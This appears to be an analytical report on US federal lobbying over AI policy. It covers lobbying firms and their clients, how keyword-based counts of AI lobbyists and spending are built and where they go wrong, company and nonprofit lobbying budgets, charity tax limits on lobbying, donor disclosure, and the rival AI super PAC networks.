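The largest AI practices belong to firms that were already prominent. Bruce Mehlman's clients include IBM, Andreessen Horowitz, the Technology CEO Council and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice models. According to Bloomberg Government, he was at the White House on 10 December 2025 when technology executives met President Trump and successfully pressed for more exports of AI chips and tools. His presence suggests that he supplies access, although the executives could presumably have got the meeting without him. Mehlman describes his job as explaining Washington and Silicon Valley to each other, which is closer to supplying expertise.

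DLA Piper can offer several of the four services at once. Tony Samp ran the Senate AI Caucus and worked for Senator Martin Heinrich. His colleague Richard Burr is a former Republican senator who chaired the Intelligence Committee. The firm represents OpenAI, Lazarus AI, the robotics company Boston Dynamics and a trade association for automation.

Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck lobbies for Nvidia, Toast and the data analysis company Palantir. It was the top-earning lobbying firm of 2024 and came second to Ballard in 2025. Holland & Knight, which has one of the more prominent AI practices in Washington, earned $2.43 million from clients with AI issues in the first three quarters of 2025, less than 3 percent of the total for all firms.

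Small firms depend much more on clients with an interest in AI. Hettinger Strategy Group and TwinLogic Strategies each get over 30 percent of their federal lobbying revenue from such clients, and Jeffries Strategies gets all of it from them. These percentages exaggerate how much of the work is about AI, because Bloomberg Government counted the whole payment whenever a report contained one of its keywords. If Google paid a firm to lobby on both AI and antitrust, all of the money counted.

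### Why so many come from House Judiciary

Several of the firms that depend most on AI have leaders who worked for the House Judiciary Committee or its former chairman, Bob Goodlatte.

| Firm | Judiciary connection | Clients with an interest in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goodlatte Group | Bob Goodlatte, former chairman | Association of American Publishers, Walt Disney |
| Jeffries Strategies | E. Stewart Jeffries, Republican antitrust counsel for seven years, later at Google | Google, Amazon, Meta, Uber |
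| Radius Advocacy | Carl Thorsen, former counsel | Bria AI |
| TwinLogic Strategies | Elizabeth Frazee, former aide to Goodlatte; Greg Barnes, former Democratic committee staffer | X Corp., Tools for Humanity |

Thorsen's explanation is that the Judiciary Committee handles intellectual property, competition, regulatory reform and federal criminal law, all of which come up when Congress legislates on AI. Publishers and Disney have an interest in copyright, and Google and Meta in antitrust. Many of these clients would have needed former Judiciary staff before ChatGPT existed, so some of the firms' "AI lobbying" is probably older work with AI added.

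Frazee's success also suggests that clients pay for more than access to a lobbyist's old boss. Goodlatte has left Congress and now runs his own lobbying firm, so he can't give her the access a sitting chairman could. Her clients must value something else, whether that is her other contacts, her decades of work on technology policy or her knowledge of how the committee operates.

The AI policy nonprofits chose lobbyists with different backgrounds. ARI's newest firm assigned two former Senate Commerce Committee staffers, and the AI Policy Network hired a former member of the House Intelligence Committee. Those backgrounds suit clients that want to discuss new AI rules or national security and have little at stake in copyright or antitrust.

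### When one firm has clients on both sides

Holland & Knight's AI clients include Waymo, which operates driverless cars, and the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises how technology companies design their products. The two may never have disagreed about a bill. Waymo probably counts as an AI client only because Bloomberg Government's keywords include "self-driving".

A conflict would arise if the Center and Waymo wanted opposite things from the same provision. Suppose Congress took up a bill that let people sue over harm caused by AI, and its definition of AI covered driverless cars. The Center might want the bill passed as written, while Waymo might want cars taken out. Holland & Knight would struggle to argue both positions convincingly to the same senator.

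Brownstein is a more worrying example. It lobbied for Nvidia on international trade in semiconductors, and the American Security Fund also paid it for strategic consulting. Nvidia has fought restrictions on its sales abroad, while the fund's own lobbyist has worked on the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, presumably in favour of both. Brownstein may have done the two jobs at different times, or advised the fund on something unrelated to chips. If the work overlapped, the fund would have been taking strategic advice from a firm that its main opponent was also paying.

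The LDA makes some conflicts easier to find, because a nonprofit can look up a firm's other clients before hiring it. But this check would miss clients who pay only for advice and new clients whose registrations aren't due yet. The filings also don't show which side a client is on.

A careful nonprofit would ask the firm about conflicts of interest and put the answer in the contract. It could require the firm to name every client with an interest in the same bills, give notice before taking on another, and let the nonprofit leave without penalty if the clients' interests conflict. Lobbying contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how often AI clients get such terms.

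Lobbying firms are willing to represent business rivals. Jeffries Strategies lobbies for Google, Amazon and Meta at the same time. Companies that compete for customers often want the same law, and when they do, sharing a lobbyist does them little harm. DLA Piper would find it much harder to represent both OpenAI and a nonprofit that wants the government to audit OpenAI. Such conflicts may be one reason the AI policy nonprofits with confirmed lobbying contracts in 2024 and 2025 mostly used firms without a well-known AI industry practice, and price may be another.

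### Does a small client get less attention?

A nonprofit on a small retainer has some reason to worry that its lobbying firm will give it too little time, since a firm on a flat fee earns nothing more for extra hours and could spend them on other clients. The AI Policy Network paid Skyline Capitol about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. The same fee would have been about a quarter of 1 percent of Brownstein's 2025 lobbying revenue of $73.9 million, so losing such a client would hardly have affected Brownstein's income.

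The attention a client gets depends as much on the firm's size as on the fee. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that the average outside firm had only 2.8 lobbyists, and a firm that small has good reason not to neglect a client paying $180,000.

Firms may also keep their best contacts for clients who pay extra. Egerod and McCrain found that when a lobbyist moved into government, his old firm gained no additional clients and earned most of the new money from existing ones. They conclude that firms sell such connections as a premium service. A client that can't pay a higher retainer may get little benefit from these connections.

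A nonprofit client can give a lobbying firm more than a fee. Paul Stimers of Holland & Knight told Bloomberg Government that he was in the room with Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates at a Senate discussion of AI policy while working for the Center for Humane Technology. A lobbyist who wants more AI clients has good reason to value such an invitation, and here the nonprofit may have given its lobbyist access as well as receiving it from him.

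### The case for hiring in-house

An in-house lobbyist has no other clients and can change direction whenever the organisation does. The organisation also keeps her knowledge of the cause for as long as she stays, while a firm can move its lobbyists to other work.

The research on fees suggests that a nonprofit should be especially reluctant to pay an outside firm for policy expertise, because its market price is low and a group with its own AI researchers already has plenty. A nonprofit may not need a firm for basic access either. Mike Hettinger, who runs Hettinger Strategy Group, says that people in Congress "jump" at the mention of AI, and the Center for AI Policy had regular meetings with congressional aides after it stopped using an outside firm.

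In-house lobbyists have weaker political connections than outside lobbyists. Bertrand and colleagues found that outside lobbyists were more than twice as likely to have donated to a politician, which was their measure of a connection. They also describe a common view of in-house lobbyists as watchdogs who follow Congress day to day and call in professionals when something important comes up. That view understates the experience of ARI's first two in-house lobbyists, who had both held senior Senate jobs. But two people can know only so many offices, and Kountoupes gave ARI six more lobbyists, from both parties.

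It makes sense for most AI nonprofits with enough money to employ policy experts and hire outside lobbyists for their contacts. Those contacts lose value when officials leave or a party loses power, and ending a contract is easier than dismissing an employee. The AI Policy Network's outside team was all Republican in 2025, but by July 2026 the group was also reporting two former Democratic aides among its lobbyists.

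## How much AI lobbying there is, in lobbyists, clients and dollars

Nobody keeps an official count of AI lobbying, so researchers search lobbying filings for AI keywords and count the people, clients or money in the reports that match. By all of these measures, AI lobbying has grown several times over since 2022. But a report that mentions AI once counts as much as one entirely about AI, so the figures are better evidence of how many lobbyists mention AI than of how much work they do on it.

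### Lobbyists, clients and pairs

The most detailed count comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched House filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as facial recognition. Anyone who reported work on these subjects at least once in the year counts as one lobbyist, and the companies, trade groups and nonprofits they did that work for count as clients. Tanglis and O'Grady also count lobbyist-client pairs, so one lobbyist who works on AI for five clients makes five pairs.

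| Year | Lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients | Lobbyist-client pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 | 1,669 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | 6,110 |

The percentages use a count of all federal lobbyists (13,699 in 2025) by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics.

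From 2022 to 2025, the number of AI lobbyists rose by 168 percent and the number of lobbyist-client pairs by 265 percent. Pairs grew faster because the average AI lobbyist went from 1.3 AI clients to 1.7. The average client's team grew only from 5.5 lobbyists to 6.0, so most of the increase in pairs came from additional clients. Growth in the number of lobbyists slowed from 66 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025.

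*AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) gives the correct number of lobbyists, but then reports that the number had "skyrocketed to 6,110" by 2025. The 6,110 figure counts pairs rather than people. That many people would be 45 percent of all federal lobbyists.

Corporate clients, including corporate trade groups, accounted for 5,016 of the pairs in 2025, or 82 percent. The other 18 percent covers unions, universities and every kind of advocacy group, so AI policy nonprofits are only a small part of that share. Software and services companies accounted for 1,448 pairs, about 24 percent of the total. Tanglis and O'Grady give 30 percent, but that seems to be a share of the companies' pairs alone. Most of the rest came from other industries, including 382 pairs for financial services and 259 for defence.

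A client's number of AI lobbyists is a poor measure of how much it cares about AI policy, because a large company with a big lobbying team ranks high if its reports mention AI anywhere. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit, which sells tax software, came fourth with 51, ahead of Amazon and Google. Nvidia and Walmart each had 28. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the 31 highest-ranked clients.

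Data centre lobbyists are a small share of the total. Tanglis and O'Grady found 68 of them in 2022 and 406 in 2025, an increase of 497 percent. The web version of their report gives 449 percent for the same period, but that is the increase from 2023, when there were 74.

### Why counts of clients disagree

OpenSecrets counted 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025, 250 fewer than Public Citizen. Its analysis, which Truthout republished as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus*, also found more than 3,500 reports that mention AI. Part of the gap arises because Public Citizen also searched for driverless cars and data centres. However, 90 percent of Public Citizen's AI lobbyists matched the search for AI itself. If the same is true of clients, dropping the other terms would remove only about 100 of them. The two groups may also combine subsidiaries with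 their parent companies differently. Public Citizen, for instance, counts Waymo as part of Google.

The choice of keywords affects the growth rate too. Public Citizen's earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), did not search for data centres. It found 272 clients in 2022 and 566 in 2023, an increase of 108 percent. With data centres added, the increase is 95 percent. Henshall (2024), in TIME, counts 158 organisations in 2022 and 451 in 2023, an increase of 185 percent. A narrow search finds fewer clients but faster growth, because it leaves out companies that were already lobbying on driverless cars before ChatGPT.

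The counts also depend on the length of the period. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that the Financial Times counted more than 500 organisations in the first half of 2025. That was about the same as in the first half of 2024, while Public Citizen's full-year count rose by 25 percent. Both can be right if most of the newcomers arrived in the second half of 2025.

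### Income from AI-tagged reports

Bloomberg Government searches outside lobbying firms' quarterly reports for a list of AI keywords and adds up the income in every report that matches. Its total for 2025 was almost $130 million, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier.

This total excludes the reports that organisations file on their own lobbying, so it includes the fees Meta pays to outside firms but not what it spends on its in-house team. The exclusion at least prevents Bloomberg from counting the same fee in both the firm's report and the client's.

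By Bloomberg's count, firms earned almost $420 million from AI-tagged reports between 2019 and 2025, nearly $300 million of it after the start of 2023. The remaining $120 million or so works out to about $30 million a year for 2019 through 2022. The 2025 total is more than four times that.

A later Bloomberg figure is inconsistent with its earlier ones. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. That is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg called a record at the end of 2025. It would also leave too little for the next two quarters, because Bloomberg Government had earlier put the first three quarters of 2025 at almost $92 million. Bloomberg probably widened its search or changed its method. The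 jump from $37.2 million to $53 million in one quarter is therefore unreliable, though the 36 percent increase may be sound if Bloomberg recalculated both quarters in the same way.

Bloomberg Government estimates that all federal lobbying cost about $5.3 billion in 2025. AI-tagged income was about 2.5 percent of that, although a quarter of all lobbyists mentioned AI. Bloomberg excludes in-house reports, which explains part of the difference. Public Citizen also counts a lobbyist with ten clients as an AI lobbyist if he mentions AI for one of them, while Bloomberg leaves out the income from the other nine.

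### One $50,000 report on five issues

Suppose a manufacturer pays a lobbying firm $50,000 for a quarter, and the firm's report lists five issues: tariffs, corporate tax, a defence contract, a pipeline permit and AI. Bloomberg would add the full $50,000 to its AI total. Dividing the fee equally among the five issues would give $10,000. The true figure could be lower if the firm made one phone call about AI, or much higher if AI took up most of the work. The law does not require the firm to divide its income by issue, so readers cannot work out the AI share from the report.

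The same problem can make spending appear to grow when it hasn't. If the manufacturer paid $50,000 a quarter in 2022 and still pays that now, but the firm has added AI to its reports, Bloomberg's yearly total rises by $200,000 without any new money. If every report in the 2025 total looked like this one, an equal split would reduce the total from $130 million to $26 million. That is an extreme case, because some clients hire firms only for AI.

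Defence contractors' AI lobbying is an example of existing work under a new label. OpenSecrets found that Lockheed Martin listed AI in the same entry as hypersonic missiles, munitions and the F-35 fighter. Lockheed spent $15.7 million on lobbying in 2025, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of that concerned AI. Huntington Ingalls, a shipbuilder, listed an AI product alongside submarines and destroyers. Each company counts as one AI client, as does a nonprofit that lobbies only on AI.

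Smaller defence companies that build AI systems are easier to classify. Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles and weapons, raised its lobbying budget from $550,000 in 2024 to $910,000 in 2025. Shield AI spent $1.4 million. These companies mainly want the Pentagon to buy their products, so their spending is clearly AI lobbying but has little to do with rules for frontier AI.

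Bloomberg's keyword list also includes terms that are much broader than AI, such as "big data", "robotics", "internet of things", "augmented reality" and "smart glasses". A report about safety rules for factory robots would match even if it never mentioned AI. These terms and those for driverless cars probably account for much of the $30 million a year that firms earned before ChatGPT made AI a political issue.

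The highest dollar figures count everything that AI clients spend on lobbying. According to Cheng and Tanglis, OpenSecrets found that groups that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million that year lobbying on all issues. Bloomberg's total for 2023 and 2024 is only about $170 million. The larger number measures the overall lobbying budgets of organisations interested in AI and is useless as an estimate of what they spend lobbying on AI.

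### What a keyword search misses

Keyword searches also miss some AI lobbying. Brownstein's reports for Nvidia describe issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry", which contains none of Bloomberg's keywords. A report with only that description would not match, though it could easily concern AI chips. A search would also miss a firm that lobbied on the moratorium on state AI laws in H.R. 1, the 2025 budget bill, but named only the bill in its report.

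Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that their search undercounts AI lobbying. They give the example of companies that write "energy infrastructure" when they have lobbied on data centres. That phrase covers too many other subjects to be a safe search term.

A change in terminology may soon make keyword counts of AI lobbying less reliable. Donald Trump has signed an executive order that renames AI "superintelligence", and Anthropic lobbied on the order in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Bloomberg's published keyword list does not include the new term. If lobbyists adopt it and drop "AI", a search with the old list would show a false decline in AI lobbying.

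Some efforts to influence policy do not appear in lobbying filings, so no keyword search of the filings will find them. Richard Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, now runs a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition in negotiations at PJM, the organisation that runs the electricity market for 13 states and Washington. Tanglis and O'Grady note that this work does not show up in lobbying data, although PJM's rules help determine how data centres get their power.

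### What the companies report spending

A company's own quarterly report gives its total lobbying expenses, which should include what it pays outside firms. Finding these totals doesn't require a keyword search, but they cover every subject the company lobbies on. They are good evidence of how much an AI developer's lobbying has grown, but poor evidence of how much Meta or Amazon lobbies on AI.

Frontier developers started with very small lobbying budgets. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Meta spent $5.1 million in the same quarter. OpenAI spent $260,000 in all of 2023, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, or $380,000, according to the Financial Times.

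Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up nearly 70 percent, and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, up more than 330 percent. Those increases imply that OpenAI spent about $1.8 million in 2024 and Anthropic about $0.7 million, so Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, gives 2025 totals for larger companies: $26.29 million for Meta, $17.89 million for Amazon, $13.10 million for Alphabet, $9.36 million for Microsoft and $4.9 million for Nvidia. Meta spent more than any other company in any industry.

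Anthropic and OpenAI raised their lobbying spending every quarter in 2026, while Meta's fell. Most of the first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and Nvidia's comes from Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions armies of lobbyists* (2026). Most of the second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The third-quarter figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and Meta's comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

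The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and a dash means the figure is unconfirmed.

| Company | Q3 2023 | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | — | 0.56 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | — | — | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Meta | 5.1 | — | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | — | 4.4 | — | — |
| Google | 3.0 | — | 2.9 | 3.57 | — |
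| Microsoft | 2.3 | — | 2.4 | 2.69 | — |
| Apple | 1.8 | — | — | — | 3.1 |

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5.7 million on lobbying and OpenAI about $3.7 million, so both had passed their 2025 totals, while Amazon and Google spent almost the same in the first quarter of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2023.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the recent growth in the technology industry's lobbying spending. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) found that 11 large technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, $3.7 million more than a year before. Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for roughly $3.2 million of that increase.

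Totals for a company's lobbying spending vary between sources because large groups file under several names. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One gives $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet, probably because Issue One included more subsidiaries. For Microsoft in 2025, OpenSecrets gives $10.1 million and Bloomberg gives $9.36 million.

Nvidia reports its lobbying spending under the tax code's definition, which also covers state lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the LDA's. Nvidia's $2.15 million and Anthropic's $2.11 million in the third quarter are therefore too close to show which company spent more on federal lobbying.

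### Fees to outside firms

Companies' lobbying expenses and lobbying firms' income include some of the same money, so a table that mixes them will mislead. For the first quarter of 2026, Oprysko reports the payments to outside firms that appear in Bloomberg's AI data, and these can be compared with the companies' total lobbying expenses.

| Client | Total expenses, Q1 2026 | Paid to outside firms | Outside share |
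|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $2.4 million | $772,000 | 32% |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $490,000 | 31% |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $330,000 | 33% |

A ranking by fees to outside firms can differ greatly from a ranking by total expenses. Coretsu, a start-up that sells AI tools to government, paid five firms $610,000 that quarter, more than Anthropic or OpenAI. In 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid more to outside lobbyists than Apple or Anthropic did. This mostly reflects how the companies organise their lobbying. Apple has a large in-house team, which Bloomberg's data exclude.

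The overlap probably explains a discrepancy in the latest figures. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. The three companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. The companies' accounting methods, which Infobae blames for the difference, cannot explain it, because they affect what each company reports but not the sum of the amounts already reported.

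More likely, POGO added the outside firms' income to the companies' expenses, counting the fees twice. POGO's total is 30 percent higher than the sum of the companies' reports. In the first quarter, outside fees were 31 percent of Anthropic's expenses and 33 percent of OpenAI's, so double counting would inflate the total by about that much. The same mistake may also have inflated POGO's estimate that the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. POGO's growth rates, 23 percent over the previous quarter and 61 percent over the previous year, are probably less affected, since the error would raise both the earlier and the later figures.

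The Financial Times may have made the same mistake for OpenAI. It gives $1.8 million for the first half of 2025, while OpenAI's own reports imply about $1.2 million.

### The nonprofits against one developer, and against Meta

Nobody has published a total for lobbying spending by the AI policy nonprofits. OpenSecrets writes that groups focused on AI governance typically spend in "the low six figures or less". That is true of most of them, but ARI spends more. Adding up the figures already given for each group would give a rough total for 2025.

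| Nonprofit | Estimate for 2025 | How the estimate works |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | $1.05 million to $1.6 million | A year at its average since April 2024; the higher figure may count outside fees twice |
| AI Policy Network | $410,000 | Its spending to September, continued at the same rate to December |
| Future of Life Institute | $170,000 | Average outside fees only |
| American Security Fund | $120,000 | Allegiance's fees only |
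| Center for AI Policy | $75,000 to $150,000 | One or two quarters before it closed |

These amounts add up to between $1.8 million and $2.5 million. The true total is higher, because the estimate leaves out Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the American Security Fund's second lobbying firm and any lobbyists that the Future of Life Institute employed directly. ARI accounts for more than half of the estimate, so the estimate's accuracy depends mostly on ARI's figures.

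On this estimate, the nonprofits together spent about 60 to 80 percent as much as either OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, and 7 to 9 percent as much as Meta.

The comparison with one developer is much fairer than the comparison with Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so most of their lobbying concerns AI in some form, even when the subject is copyright or government contracts. Meta also lobbies on children's online safety, privacy and other matters that it would lobby on even if it had never built an AI model. How much Meta spends on AI lobbying is unknown. Spending 7 to 9 percent of its lobbying budget on AI would have matched the nonprofits' entire estimated budget, and Meta probably spent more than that, since 55 of its lobbyists reported work on AI.

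Comparing all the nonprofits with a single company understates how much more the industry spends. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6.1 million in 2025, about two and a half to three and a half times the estimate for the nonprofits. That ratio is a minimum for the whole industry because it leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also build frontier models and lobby on AI. Adding Nvidia's $4.9 million would raise it to between 4.5 and 6 times, if all of Nvidia's lobbying counted as AI lobbying.

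These ratios do not compare supporters of regulation with opponents. The AI Policy Network and ARI have spent large sums lobbying for rules. The Alliance for Secure AI Action also has registered lobbyists, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs it, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO says some AI companies favour more oversight. Any money OpenAI spends lobbying on energy permits also neither supports nor opposes government testing of frontier models.

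The gap has probably widened in 2026, at least in dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $9.4 million between January and September. To keep the same ratio, the nonprofits would have had to spend $2.8 million to $3.8 million in those nine months, more than their estimated total for all of 2025. The nonprofits have raised their spending, since the AI Policy Network has enlarged its team and ARI has hired a fourth firm, but it is unconfirmed whether they have come close to that amount.

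## Donors, tax limits and political spending outside lobbying reports

The AI policy nonprofits spent roughly $2 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Tax law bars charitable foundations, which fund much AI policy work, from paying for lobbying. Groups on both sides of the debate over AI rules have put far more money into elections, which lobbying reports do not cover.

### How much a charity may spend on lobbying

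A charity, or 501(c)(3), can choose between two tests of how much it may lobby. Under the default test, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what it does, and the tax code doesn't define "substantial". A charity that fails can lose its tax exemption and owe a tax of 5 percent of that year's lobbying spending, according to the IRS. Managers who agreed to the spending knowing that the charity would likely lose its exemption can owe another 5 percent.

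The alternative is section 501(h) of the tax code, which sets a dollar limit based on the charity's exempt-purpose spending, roughly everything it spends on its mission. The scale below comes from the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* and Political Law Briefing (2026).

| Exempt-purpose spending in the year | Lobbying limit |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20 percent of the spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000, plus 15 percent of the amount above $500,000 |
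| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000, plus 10 percent of the amount above $1 million |
| More than $1.5 million | $225,000, plus 5 percent of the amount above $1.5 million, up to a limit of $1 million |

A charity that spends $3 million on its mission has a lobbying limit of $300,000, which is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million plus 5 percent of the other $1.5 million, or $75,000. At most a quarter of the limit, or $75,000, may go to appeals that urge the public to contact legislators. A charity that spends the maximum on these appeals has $225,000 left for lobbying legislators directly.

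A charity that goes over the limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess. If this one spent $340,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe $10,000. It would risk losing its exemption only if its lobbying spending, measured over four years, exceeded 150 percent of the limit. To use this test, the charity files a one-page form.

The limit reaches its maximum of $1 million when a charity spends $17 million a year. ARI's estimated lobbying for 2025, $1.05 million to $1.6 million, would have exceeded the limit for a charity of any size. The AI Policy Network's $410,000 would have been within the limit only for a charity spending at least $5.2 million a year. The Future of Life Institute is a charity, and its outside fees of about $170,000 a year would be within the limit for a charity spending just under $1 million.

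These comparisons are approximate because the 501(h) limit covers only attempts to influence legislation. A charity can press the Commerce Department for a stricter chip export rule or publish a balanced analysis of a bill without using any of its allowance.

### Why donors who want lobbying fund a 501(c)(4)

A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), has no such limit. Its donors give up the tax deduction they would get for a gift to charity, but it can spend all of the money on lobbying. If a charity gives its sister organisation money to lobby with, the grant counts towards the charity's own lobbying limit.

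Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, have the least freedom to lobby. They cannot use the 501(h) test, and they pay a tax on anything they spend on lobbying. They can still support charities that lobby, in two main ways. They can make general support grants that aren't earmarked for lobbying, or fund a specific project up to the cost of its non-lobbying parts. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI testing and expects to spend $100,000 of that on lobbying, a foundation can give up to $400,000.

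A foundation therefore couldn't pay Skyline Capitol's retainer, but it could pay a charity's rent and researchers, which would free other donors' money for lobbying.

### When a donor appears in a lobbying filing

Few donors appear on line 13 of the lobbying registration, because an organisation is listed only if it takes an active part in the lobbying as well as paying for it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Actively Participates* gives examples such as helping to choose the lobbyists, ranking the client's legislative priorities, designing its strategy or sitting on a committee that makes lobbying decisions.

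Suppose a grantmaker gives an AI nonprofit $1 million. The nonprofit would probably have to list the grantmaker on the lobbying disclosure form if the grantmaker's programme officer helped interview lobbying firms, but not if she only read the annual report.

The LDA also exempts individuals who donate to a client, so a billionaire who gives personally does not have to be named on the form. A donor organisation can usually be omitted too if the client names it as a contributor on a public website.

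Tax returns reveal somewhat more about a nonprofit's donors. The public copy of a nonprofit's own return normally leaves out their names, unless it is a private foundation. But organisations that make grants must list the recipients on their returns, so a researcher can look for the nonprofit in the returns of likely donors. This doesn't work for individual donors, whose returns are private. It is also slow, since a nonprofit with an extension can file its 2025 return as late as November 2026.

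### Who funds the groups

The Future of Life Institute received its largest gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million. Elon Musk had given $10 million in 2015. The institute's lobbying registrations would not have to name either man.

The Center for AI Safety, whose action fund lobbies in-house, received about $9 million in general support from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, according to the funder's grant pages. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, much of it through their private foundation, Good Ventures. Because a private foundation can't pay for lobbying, Open Philanthropy also has a separate 501(c)(4), the Open Philanthropy Action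 Fund, which can. How much that fund has given to the groups that hired lobbying firms is unconfirmed.

Donors to ARI, the AI Policy Network and the American Security Fund are harder to trace. The American Security Fund's return shows what it paid Allegiance and Brownstein, but its donors are not public. The main donors to ARI and the AI Policy Network are unconfirmed.

### One donor network, or several?

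Critics say a small circle of donors funds groups that look independent. They usually mean Open Philanthropy and other donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good and has given heavily to work on AI risk.

The best-known version of the criticism concerns paid fellowships. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid AI fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some worked for committees that would write AI laws. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the programme doesn't promote particular policies and that the funder doesn't choose the fellows or direct their work.

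These fellowships give congressional offices free expertise. A fellow who advises the senator she works for isn't lobbying on the funder's behalf, so the cost doesn't appear in lobbying reports. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, for information about their funding. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, denied that Musk funded the group and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics.

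The criticism is partly right. If several nonprofits depend on one funder, a list of six groups lobbying for AI safety exaggerates how many independent supporters the cause has. The funder could also weaken all of them at once by withdrawing its support. But a shared funder doesn't show that the groups take orders from it, and the Future of Life Institute's fortune came from a different donor.

Funding on the industry's side is at least as concentrated. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light regulation, has several arms that "draw on the same core backers", according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology money in politics.

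### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It reports its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Lobbyists and their employers must report some political contributions under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), but not gifts to super PACs.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Its Democratic committee is called Think Big, and its Republican committee is called American Mission. An affiliated 501(c)(4), Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

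According to NOTUS (2026), Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. But the network's main committee had received only $75.98 million by 14 October 2026, the latest date for which its FEC totals are available, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). The rest may be unpaid pledges or money held by the nonprofit. The committee had paid out $52.16 million, including $47 million to other committees, and had $23.82 million left. Adding the $47 million to those committees' own spending would count it twice.

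Four people seem to have supplied nearly all of the $75.98 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI describes itself as independent of the network.

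Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later in response. It consists of a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, and three super PACs, including one for each party. Public First Action also lobbies officials directly. It said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

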